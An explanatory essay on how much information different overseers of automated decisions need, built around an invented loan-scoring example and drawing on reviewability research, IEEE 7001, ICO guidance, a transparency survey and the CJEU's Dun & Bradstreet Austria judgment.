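# How much information is needed to oversee automated decisions, and how it should vary with the overseer and the stakes

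## What can be recorded about an automated decision, and at what levels of detail?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or organisation that software makes, or that a human makes relying on information from software. Banks refuse loans this way, employers sift job applications, and public authorities settle claims for welfare, housing and immigration status. This definition follows *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) and is deliberately broad, including decisions that a person signs and for which software supplied only part of the material. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data, applies its stricter rules more narrowly, only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

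An overseer is anyone who checks an automated decision or the system behind it. This can be the operator, the staff member who uses the system's output and can accept, change or reject it. It can also be a lawyer, an auditor, a regulator, an engineer or the person affected by the decision. Most overseers depend on information that somebody else holds. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant for a rental subsidy who could not find out how an automated system calculated the subsidy, because the system came from an outside company and counted as protected intellectual property.

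A record of an automated decision can range from one sentence on the outcome to every input, step and setting. This level of detail is called granularity. The right granularity depends on who is checking the decision and on the stakes, meaning how much a wrong decision would harm the people it affects. The stakes depend on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it and how many people it would affect. Choosing the right granularity first requires knowing what can be recorded.

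### Records from a system and records about it

A record is any information kept about a system or its decisions, whether people or the software wrote it. A log is a record that the software writes automatically while it runs. An explanation is an account of how or why a decision was made, prepared for a particular reader, and its writer has to rely on records or guess.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides records into those from a system and those about it. Records from a system cover who used it, on what inputs and with what result, as in a lender's timestamped log entry for a score. Records about a system cover how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. They include risk assessments, training data and staff manuals. The minutes of the meeting at which the lender's managers set the pass mark would also be a record about the system.

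Chappidi and colleagues also separate passive records, which software captures automatically, from active ones, which a person has to write. The two distinctions are independent. For example, an operator's note on why she overrode a score is an active record of something that happened in one case, and software could not have captured her reason automatically.

An overseer often needs both a system's documentation and the records of its use, because practice drifts from written procedures. A lender's procedures may require an operator to review every refusal, but only a record of actual use can show whether anyone does. The overseer also needs documentation to learn why the lender decided to consider how long applicants have lived at an address, since logs don't contain that reasoning.

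### Who owes an account to whom

Much of the writing on records for automated decisions uses a definition of accountability from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a refused loan, the actor is the lender, and the forum might be an ombudsman, a court or a regulator.

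On this definition, publishing information is not enough. A lender that posts its source code online is not reporting to anyone in particular and has no duty to answer readers' questions. The consequences can be informal, however. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose penalties, but Bovens still counts them as forums because they can be very effective in securing redress.

Two problems he describes bear directly on record-keeping. The first is what he calls the problem of many eyes. A public body faces at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), which generally want different information and apply different standards to it. A record that satisfies an auditor may be of no use to a court. The second is the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. If the record omits names, roles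 and dates, the forum does not know whom to question.

### One refusal at six levels

An invented example makes the levels of detail easier to compare. A lender scores loan applications with a points table. An applicant gets 40 points for each £10,000 of income, loses 30 for each missed payment and gains 5 for each year at the current address. The pass mark is 100. An operator sees the score and may override it. One applicant has an income of £30,000, two missed payments and four years at the address, so the score is 120 − 60 + 20 = 80. The operator does not override it, and the lender refuses the loan.

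| Level | What it contains for this refusal |
|---|---|
| 1. Notice of automation | A computer system assessed the application. |
| 2. Outcome and main reasons | The lender refused the loan, mainly because of missed payments. |
| 3. Counterfactual | With one missed payment fewer, the score would have been 110 and the applicant would have got the loan. |
| 4. Each input's contribution | Income +120, missed payments −60, years at address +20; total 80 against a pass mark of 100. |
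| 5. Case file | The three inputs and the source of each, the version of the points table, the pass mark in force, what the operator saw and did, and the times. |
| 6. System file | Why the lender chose these inputs and points, the past loans it derived them from, the test results and the code. |

From the notice, the applicant learns only that there is something to ask about. Somebody has to choose the main reasons, so they are less solid than they look. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes how this works under US credit rules. A lender must disclose its "principal reasons" for a refusal, in practice no more than four, but neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. The official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants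 who only just passed or all applicants.

The choice of comparison group can change which reason the lender gives. In the invented example, if people who just passed average 100 points for income, −15 for missed payments and 20 for years at the address, the applicant falls short only on missed payments, by 45 points. If the lender instead uses the averages for all applicants, and these are 160, −30 and 50, the largest shortfall is income, at 40 points, followed by missed payments and address at 30 each. The lender could honestly give either reason. The commentary also allows the lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

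A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain decisions to the people they affect. In the paper's example, an applicant earning £30,000 is told that they would have received the loan if they had earned £45,000. Such explanations are appealing because they tie the outcome to facts about the applicant without conveying the model's internal state, which can include millions of variables.

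Wachter and colleagues point out that several counterfactuals can be true at once. For the invented applicant, £5,000 more income gives exactly 100 points, and so do four more years at the address. Unless the lender lists every counterfactual, it chooses which one the applicant hears about. Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice gives the lender a good deal of unchecked power. They also say that a change in an input is not the same as an action. For example, if the applicant moves house for a job that pays £35,000, the years at the address go back to zero and the score is 140 − 60 + 0 = 80, the same as before.

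They also hold that the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. Main reasons justify the decision by identifying what counted against the applicant. A counterfactual works as advice, which can omit the largest deduction. An applicant who hears only about the missing £5,000 doesn't learn that missed payments took 60 points off their score. The counterfactual about missed payments is poor advice, because nobody can go back and pay on time. But it is very useful to someone who disputes one of the two missed payments, since it shows that winning the dispute would reverse the outcome.

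Each input's contribution to a decision can be calculated exactly for a points table but only estimated for a complex model, and the estimate depends on the method. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, use a model's behaviour to estimate how far each input pushed the result up or down. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, compared the two methods' overall rankings of inputs across 100 test cases. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, but the order matched poorly, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP.

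*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a different sort of instability, which appeared when numerical values were grouped into bands during data preparation. The sizes of the inputs' contributions shifted by as much as 59 times the sampling noise of the estimation method, although the model's accuracy did not change. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same throughout. A lender that stores contributions for a complex model should therefore store the method and the data preparation with them, and a reader has better grounds for trusting the list of important inputs than the sizes of their contributions.

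The reasons, the counterfactual and the contributions are useful only if the inputs are correct. If one of the missed payments belongs to a stranger with the same name, all three will be consistent with the refusal even though it is wrong. An overseer can find that error only in the case file, which holds the source of each input. An overseer who also has the pass mark and the version of the points table can recompute the score.

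Recomputing a decision is harder when a language model is involved. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use at the time, which prompt templates (standing instructions that frame each question) and generation settings were active, and who approved this setup. In many organisations, they write, these details are scattered across configuration files, engineers' tools and email threads.

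AI agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling other software, add a chain of intermediate steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected. Even such a log may not show which step was responsible for the outcome. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, tests two rules for assigning responsibility on an artificial chain of four steps, in which a retrieval feeds a tool call and the other two steps have no effect. The first rule selects the step at which the outcome became fixed, which was the tool call in all 60 trial runs. The second selects the step whose own action made the difference, and it picked the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Both answers are defensible, so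 "contribution" has no settled meaning for an agent until someone states which question they are asking. Mahale has not run the planned experiment on a live system, and it is unknown how often the two rules give different answers in real lending.

The system file applies to every decision the system makes. An overseer can consult it to find out why the lender gives points for years at an address, which may count against renters and recent arrivals, and whether anyone considered that before launch. Part of the file is often a model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose and test results. Ojewale and colleagues object that such documents describe a system at only one moment. They propose a continuously updated, tamper-evident record that links each technical change to the person who approved it.

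### Depth, coverage and breadth

The case file has more depth than the notice, meaning that it contains more information about one decision. Granularity also varies in coverage, which is the share of all decisions for which the lender keeps a given item, and in breadth, which is how far the records extend beyond the model to the people and procedures around it. Increasing one of these does not by itself increase the others.

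An audit for discrimination needs records covering many people, because even the most detailed record of one person's case can't show how groups were treated. Cobbe and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a US model that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers answered that among defendants with the same score, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend. Both calculations use every defendant's score, race and whether they reoffended, but no information about the inside of the model.

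The same holds for the invented lender. If it refused women more often than men with the same recorded income and missed payments, an auditor could detect this from a table with a few columns and one row per application, provided that the lender holds the applicants' sex, which the points table never uses. Since the points table uses only three inputs, the gap would have to come from the address points or from operators' overrides, so the auditor would know which case files to open. The table of applications could not reveal the stranger's missed payment, because finding that requires someone to look closely at one case.

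A broad record matters when the fault lies outside the scoring, because even a perfect account of the arithmetic wouldn't help. For example, operators may have only three minutes per application and so override no decisions, or managers may have bought the points table from a lender with quite different customers.

### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues' reviewability is the most developed framework for deciding which records to keep. A decision process is reviewable if its records let an outsider check both single decisions and the process as a whole. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Courts generally examine how a decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision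 over entirely to someone else. Courts can review decisions this way even though English law imposes no general duty to give reasons.

The framework therefore covers more than the model. To check whether a lender relied on irrelevant facts, a reviewer can examine the inputs the designers selected, the past loans they used for training, the data entered for this applicant and the information the operator relied on. None of this requires an explanation of the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues borrow from public law the habit of treating a decision as a process that begins well before the outcome and continues after it, but they do not propose holding private firms to public-law standards.

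Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing likely impacts and buying anything needed from suppliers. Model building runs from data collection and preparation through training to testing. Decision-making includes deployment, use and the consequences of each decision. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, which should produce their own records. The six levels do not fully cover these stages. The case file and the system file together cover most of commissioning, model building and use, but neither has to include what happened after the refusal, or whether earlier complaints about mistaken identity led the lender to correct anything. Cobbe and colleagues call this kind of gap "unwitting opacity", which occurs when the people responsible don't think to record organisational facts because they don't realise anyone will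 need them.

Reviewability calls for selective records, because recording everything can obscure important information and expose people's private lives. Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for what is recorded. It should be relevant to the particular relationship between actor and forum; accurate, meaning correct, complete and representative; proportionate, with a level of detail that suits the transparency the situation requires; and comprehensible to those who receive it. In the invented example, the contributions of +120, −60 and +20 would pass all four tests for an applicant who wants to understand the refusal. For an auditor looking into discrimination, they would fail on relevance and also on accuracy, because one applicant's figures are not representative.

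The tests contain no thresholds, and an organisation has to apply them in advance, because nobody can later recover information that was not logged. Cobbe and colleagues advise working out, stage by stage, who is likely to owe an account to whom, and designing the records around that. Those records may still contain nothing useful to a forum that nobody foresaw.

They also leave the format of the records open, and Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that this can let important information go unrecorded. Organisations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but not the step between them: which rule someone applied, to which material, with what authority and within what limits. For the points table this step is just addition, but it becomes important when the operator has discretion. Suppose the invented applicant missed both payments while in hospital and asked the lender to make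 allowance for it. A case file could hold the hospital letter, the score of 80, the operator's name and the time of the refusal without showing whether the operator weighed the letter and rejected it, believed the rules allowed no exception, or never opened it.

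## Which overseers need which information?

Several people may have different reasons to look into the invented applicant's refusal. The operator has to decide whether the hospital letter justifies overriding the score of 80. A regulator may want to know whether the lender treats men and women alike, and a data scientist may want to know whether the software matched the missed payments to the right person. It therefore makes sense to start from each overseer's task, as the table does for the invented lender. The last row is only a sketch, because what affected people and their lawyers receive depends largely on their legal rights.

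| Overseer | Question | Least information that answers it | Detail that gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should I override this result? | Score and pass mark; the inputs and their sources; relevant facts the points table ignores; the rules on overriding; the system's known weaknesses | Code, full test reports, the history of the points table |
| Data scientist | Where is the fault, and which other decisions does it affect? | Exact inputs and outputs of the faulty cases; the version in use; how staff prepared the data; a copy of the system for rerunning cases | Plain-language summaries, applicants' names |
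| Internal manager | Is the process working, and who should fix it if not? | Rates of refusal, override and successful complaint over time; a responsible person for each stage | Single case files, unless a rate looks wrong |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the lender follow the rules across all its decisions? | One row per application, with the outcome and the relevant characteristics; test results; a sample of case files | Explanations written for single applicants |
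| Incident investigator | What happened, in what order, and why? | A timestamped log of inputs, outputs, staff actions and system versions | Averages, accounts written after the event |
| Member of the public | Should the lender use this system at all? | What the system decides, from what data and with what overall results; who answers for it | Case files, code |
| Affected person and their lawyer | Is this decision wrong, and how can we change it? | The main reasons, the inputs and how to get a review; for the lawyer, the case file as well | Code and test data, unless the dispute is about them |

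### Operators

An operator needs enough information to disagree with the system. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The operator must have a means of intervening, the information to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role.

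Information is of little use without the other three. The briefing gives the example of a profiling system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to judge whether they suited the person. Clearer screens would have made that easier, but they would not have given advisers the time or permission to act on their judgment.

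Much of what an operator needs to know is general rather than specific to one case. The briefing recommends training on how the system works and its limits, with a sample of cases it got wrong. Operators should also learn which kind of error does more harm and what criteria to apply when using discretion. In the invented example, the operator with the hospital letter needs a rule on whether illness can excuse a missed payment more than she needs further detail about the score. She can learn that rule before she sees any applications, which leaves room on the screen for facts about the applicant. The supervisor advises against putting excessive information on the screen, but also warns against oversimplifying.

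Explanations of the score do not fill this gap. According to the briefing, the usual tools clarify how a system handles routine cases but may not reveal when it can't handle a case, which is when oversight matters most. The contributions of +120, −60 and +20 fully explain the score of 80 but don't show that the applicant was in hospital. Experiments on whether such explanations help operators catch errors have had mixed results.

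In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They knew little about the system, but had a sample solution, the students' answers and the points the system had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the system's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said it would have been easier to concentrate on overseeing the system if they had known more about it.

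When the participants then designed their own interfaces, they asked for confidence scores, accuracy figures and highlights showing which parts of an answer had earned points. All four groups added ways to sort or group the tests so that they could focus on a few, such as those that students had only just failed. Faas and colleagues suggest that the system's average confidence on each type of exercise may help more than a separate figure for every answer. They also suggest giving operators a button for changing a grade but none for accepting one, because having to accept each grade leads people to start marking again.

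These are the preferences of twelve people aged 20 to 32, and nobody tested whether the new designs would help them find more errors. The preferences do suggest that even a complete case file gives an overseer no reason to open it before another. The invented lender could easily provide such a reason, for example by listing refusals within 20 points of the pass mark and those with a letter attached.

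### Data scientists and managers

A data scientist looking for a fault needs finer detail than anyone else. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) group people who need explanations by their goals and their knowledge of the technology and the field where it is used. They argue that developers need technically faithful, granular explanations. Methods that describe a model's behaviour across many cases, or trace its internal components, suit developers best. Explanations of single decisions are more useful to operators and affected people.

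A points table has no hidden components to trace, but the data scientist still needs fine detail. Suppose one of the applicant's missed payments does belong to a stranger with the same name. She would have to find where the software matched payments to people, what rule it applied, and every other application in which it matched on the name alone. No other overseer wants that much detail about data preparation. She would also need someone to tell her that the payment was a stranger's. Dhar and colleagues rate developers' knowledge of the field as typically low, and a log that looks normal to an engineer may contain a mistake that a loan officer would notice at once.

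A manager can't read every case file and has to rely on rates, so the choice of rates matters. The European Union briefing describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices the system produced, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. A manager who looked only at the number of notices would have thought the scheme was doing well.

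The override rate can mislead as well. If the invented lender's operators never override a score, either the scores are good or nobody is checking them. A manager can find out which by having a second person review a sample of applications without seeing the scores, then comparing the results. When something goes wrong, the supervisor recommends examining the conditions an operator worked under before blaming them. The manager therefore also needs information that a log of scores wouldn't contain: how long operators have for each application, how many alerts they receive and what training they had.

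### Auditors, investigators and the public

Auditors and regulators look for patterns, so their row in the table begins with data on every application. They also have to check the system itself. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of a draft transparency standard, distinguishes two checks that safety certifiers make. Verification is checking whether the system does what its designers specified, and validation is checking whether it is the right system for the purpose. At a minimum, certifiers need a technical specification and documents showing how the maker carried out both checks. Stricter certification may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. For systems that learn, this includes the composition and origin of the training data.

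For the invented lender, verification means checking that the software adds the points correctly and applies the pass mark of 100. An auditor can do this with the points table and a modest sample of case files. Validation means checking that people with low scores are less likely to repay, which requires repayment records for many past borrowers. Even a large number of well-written letters to refused applicants would not help with either check. To compare lenders, a regulator also needs their records to define "refusal" and "override" in the same way.

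An incident investigator works backwards from a single event. Winfield and colleagues, who take the aircraft flight recorder as their model, say an investigator needs details of the events leading up to an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decision-making. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* contrasts flight recorders with the simple event recorders in driverless cars, which showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

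It is less clear whether investigators should receive an explanation or only the log. The standard's drafters disagreed about this for overseers in general. A system-generated explanation is an interpretation and can introduce bias or error. This is a strong reason to keep the raw log for investigators and store any explanation separately. An operator with three minutes per application has no time to interpret a log and may have to rely on the explanation despite the risk.

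Members of the public mostly need information about the system rather than about individual decisions. Winfield and colleagues argue that people need a basic understanding of how such systems work to debate which ones are acceptable and how to regulate them. In the draft standard, transparency for the public starts with a system identifying itself as automated at the beginning of an interaction, then adds warnings and information about the data it collects. Winfield and colleagues also call for documentaries, public debates and careful science journalism, which suggests that official documents will not reach most people. The invented lender could publish a page explaining what the score is used to decide, which three inputs it uses, how many people are refused and where to complain. The public would learn little more from case files, and publishing them would expose applicants' finances.

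### Testable levels in IEEE 7001-2021

The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe became IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved on 8 December 2021 and published on 4 March 2022. The draft covers robots and software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. It defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and presented at a level of abstraction meaningful to the recipient.

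Since no single level of abstraction suits everyone, the standard sets separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a property that a system either has or lacks, so an assessor doesn't have to judge how transparent the system seems. The table gives the levels for two of the groups, in the abbreviated form that Winfield and colleagues use for robots.

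| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A timestamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
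| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions added to the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

On the scale for investigators, each level includes those below it, and almost every step adds information. The levels for users are not cumulative, and a higher level doesn't necessarily give a user more information. The higher levels let users choose what to hear about, which offers detail without cluttering the screen. For the invented lender, a "what would you do if" function would produce counterfactuals on request, so applicants could choose which change to ask about instead of having the lender choose for them.

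A system can meet a high level for one group without doing so for the others, and Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing each level through an ethical risk assessment. In one of their examples, a fictional company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides to give users a manual and an interactive guide. For investigators, the robot logs its high-level decisions in a standard format (level 3), but not the reasons for them, since it has few behaviours and does not learn. Lawyers would get a complete audit trail of the company's quality management, risk assessment and ethical governance. The company has to write down why it rejected the higher levels, which is useful because anyone who later finds information missing can check whether the company left it out deliberately or overlooked it.

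The draft standard sets a very low minimum. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a lender that wrote a manual for its operators and did nothing else could claim compliance. Winfield and colleagues concede that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and want organisations to state the level for every group. They also report that the drafters sometimes couldn't foresee why a group would want information, which made it hard to decide what to require.

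*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), which proposes a rival checklist, finds gaps in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system. Clinicians in the example receive an interactive account of how the system works and can ask "why?" and "what if?". They aren't told how confident the system is, which Faas and colleagues' participants asked to know, and they can't ask contrastive questions, such as why the system suggested one illness rather than another. The rival checklist does not require an event recorder, on the grounds that explanations don't depend on one. That is reasonable for a checklist about explanations, but an investigator would have very little to work with without a recorder.

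### The ICO and Turing guidance

British guidance sorts information by kind instead of by level. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It is mainly about what to tell affected people, but it also covers staff and auditors. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets out six types of explanation:

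- Rationale: the reasons for the decision in plain language, such as the 60 points that the applicant lost for missed payments.
- Responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data: what information went into the decision and into building the system, and where it came from.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
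- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- Impact: how it considered and monitors the system's effects on the individual and on society.

Each type of explanation can concern the process or the outcome. For the invented lender, a data explanation about the process would describe the past loans behind the points table and how staff checked their quality. One about the outcome would list this applicant's income, missed payments and years at the address, with the source of each. Chappidi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between records about a system and records from it. A responsibility explanation is almost entirely about the process, apart from telling the person how to request a review.

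ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* gives five factors for deciding which types of explanation to put first, based largely on research with members of the public. The ICO describes the domain, or sector, as perhaps the most important. Mortgage applicants, for example, expect reasons that match established lending practice, and people in a field with a history of discrimination are likely to want a fairness explanation. The second factor is the decision's impact on the person and on society. A high impact generally favours explanations of fairness, safety and likely consequences, although the ICO says there is no fixed rule.

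The third factor is the type of data. If a decision is based on behaviour that people can change, such as spending, knowing the reasons for the decision helps them do better next time. If it is based on something like genetic data, they may care more about what the result means for them and whether it is reliable. The fourth factor is urgency. Consequences and reliability also matter more in urgent cases, because people have little time to reflect on anything else.

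The fifth factor is the audience. People who know the field can use detailed reasons, while others may get more from knowing whom to ask. The ICO advises organisations to accommodate the most vulnerable of the people affected.

For the invented refusal, the factors support different explanations. Worries about discrimination in lending favour a fairness explanation, but the applicant can change some of the inputs, which favours explaining the rationale. If they know nothing about credit scoring, the name of a person to contact may be the most useful item. The guidance has no method for ranking these or for deciding how long each explanation should be. It works well as a checklist of what a lender might forget to mention, but less well as a guide to how much detail to give. It also has little detail on what other overseers need. Under the guidance, staff should get enough detail to reason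 from the evidence with the system's limits in mind, and auditors should get whatever is "fit for the purpose of the relevant review".

The ICO still publishes the guidance, with a notice about the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the notice, the Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025 and all its provisions affecting data protection law are now in force. The notice does not identify which passages the Act affects. The six types do not depend on any particular statute, but a lender should check the guidance's statements about legal duties against current law.

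### Does a person's role predict what they need?

The IEEE standard assumes that a person's role is a good guide to the information they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) rejects job titles as a way to determine those needs. Its framework describes people by what they know, the contexts in which they know it, and their long-term goals, which it breaks down into shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. A credit analyst who is refused a loan can probably read a points table better than a newly hired operator. A journalist and a regulator who both suspect discrimination need much the same data.

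Others have reached similar conclusions. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* does not sort its requirements by group, because the boundaries between groups are unclear. Dhar and colleagues warn that professional titles create false distinctions between people with the same goal, and that one person can hold several roles, as when a developer helps with an audit. They still use four groups (developers, operators, validators and the subjects of decisions) as a guide, because each tends to have its own constraints and expectations.

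Overseers' roles are also useful for deciding what to record. A lender making that decision knows that an auditor will come but not what that auditor will know or look for. When a particular person later asks to see the records, the lender can find out what they know and want, so it has less reason to rely on their title.

The best available data on how far information needs differ between roles come from *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a survey about generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. The 400 respondents were 250 end-users, 94 builders who develop such systems or put them into products, and 56 policymakers. They rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations and confidence indicators to independent audits, and said whether a tool they used offered each one.

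The three groups wanted much the same things. Accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns in all of them, and every group rated every feature as important, with averages between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5. But policymakers rated independent audits and information about training data higher than the other groups did, and end-users gave higher ratings to citations.

The three groups differed much more in what they found in practice. Only 28% of end-users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Smith and colleagues calculated a gap for each feature by converting its importance to a 0–100 scale and subtracting the percentage of people who said it was available. The paper's text gives average gaps of 35 points for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers, but a note to one of the figures gives 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0. In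 both sets, the gap for end-users is roughly twice that for builders.

The gaps measure what people noticed, which may differ from what existed. The calculation leaves out everyone who didn't know whether a feature was available, which was 121 people for independent audits. Some of the information end-users missed was probably public. For example, only 32% of them had heard of or used model cards, compared with 76% of builders. An organisation could therefore publish everything on an overseer's list and still leave that overseer uninformed.

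The survey also tested whether people's priorities change with the situation. Everyone first read the same low-stakes scenario, in which a chatbot answers a question about the location of the magnetic north pole, and picked the three features that would help them most. People's roles made little difference to their choices in this scenario. All three groups favoured sources, an explanation and a confidence level, and only the demand for sources differed significantly, at 72% of end-users, 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders.

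Each group then read a second scenario of its own. End-users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who chose a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. Builders had to choose a model for a product, and the share who picked at least one feature about how developers build and govern a system, such as audits or test results, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers preparing a briefing asked a chatbot about transparency standards, and they did not move towards such features. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the policymakers still judging an answer, as in the first scenario, rather than making a regulatory decision.

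These shifts are weaker evidence about stakes than they appear. The north pole scenario always came first, so some of the change may be due to the order. For builders, the task changed together with the stakes. Their second list of options also omitted two features that users see directly (a label marking text as AI-generated and the system's standing instructions), and that omission alone would push some choices towards governance. For end-users, the wording of the limits option changed. The first version described the system as educational study support, which hardly matters to someone asking about the north pole. The second included advice to consult a medical professional, which is useful to someone with a headache, so the rise from 12% to 44% may partly reflect the more useful wording.

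The survey also concerned chatbots, and none of its scenarios involved an automated decision about the respondent. It recorded what people said they would find useful, which may not be what would help them spot an error. Still, the policymakers' answers fit Suresh and colleagues' view that goals and tasks matter more than titles, because they asked for a regulator's information only when they had a regulator's task. The same would apply at the invented lender, where an operator asked to check a month of her colleagues' overrides would be doing an auditor's task and would need a table of all the applications more than her usual screen.

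## How much must the person affected and their lawyer be told?

To contest the refusal, the applicant in the example needs to know which facts the lender used, which of them counted against the application, and how to get a person to review it. Suppose the lender writes that it considered an income of £30,000, two missed payments and four years at the address, and that each missed payment took 30 points off the score. The applicant can see, without any code or test results, that one of the missed payments isn't theirs and that they would have passed if it hadn't been counted.

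A lawyer or expert witness may have the harder task of checking whether the letter is true. They have to reproduce the score using the points table and pass mark that applied on the day. Even then, the lender could mislead them by handing over a false table. Suppose this table gives 30 points for each £10,000 of income, takes off 15 for each missed payment and adds 5 for each year at the address. The applicant's score would be 90 − 30 + 20 = 80, the same as under the real table.

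A second applicant's case would reveal the difference. Someone with an income of £50,000, three missed payments and two years at the address scores 200 − 90 + 10 = 120 under the real table and 150 − 45 + 10 = 115 under the false one. An expert who wants to test an explanation may therefore need data about people other than the client, who have their own claim to privacy. How far the law allows such a test depends on the country and the kind of decision.

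### The refused phone contract

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

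The dispute began when a phone company refused to let a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, take out or extend a contract for €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was too little for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

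That ruling was final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, where a contradiction emerged. The score that the agency had sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

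The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine the minimum the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four items: the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check these, the agency would also have to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

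For the invented lender, the expert's list would mean disclosing the three inputs, the points table, the contributions of +120, −60 and +20, and a year of other applicants' scores. This information is for reproducing a decision. If the other applicants' scores came with their inputs, they could also expose a false formula, as the second applicant does above. The Vienna court thought that no one could check the agency's account with less, and it asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR guarantees this much disclosure.

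### What the explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice started from the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the EU's languages. Some stress that the information should be useful or relevant, and others that it should be important. The English and German words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and easy to follow.

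Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision can generally demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result in their case.

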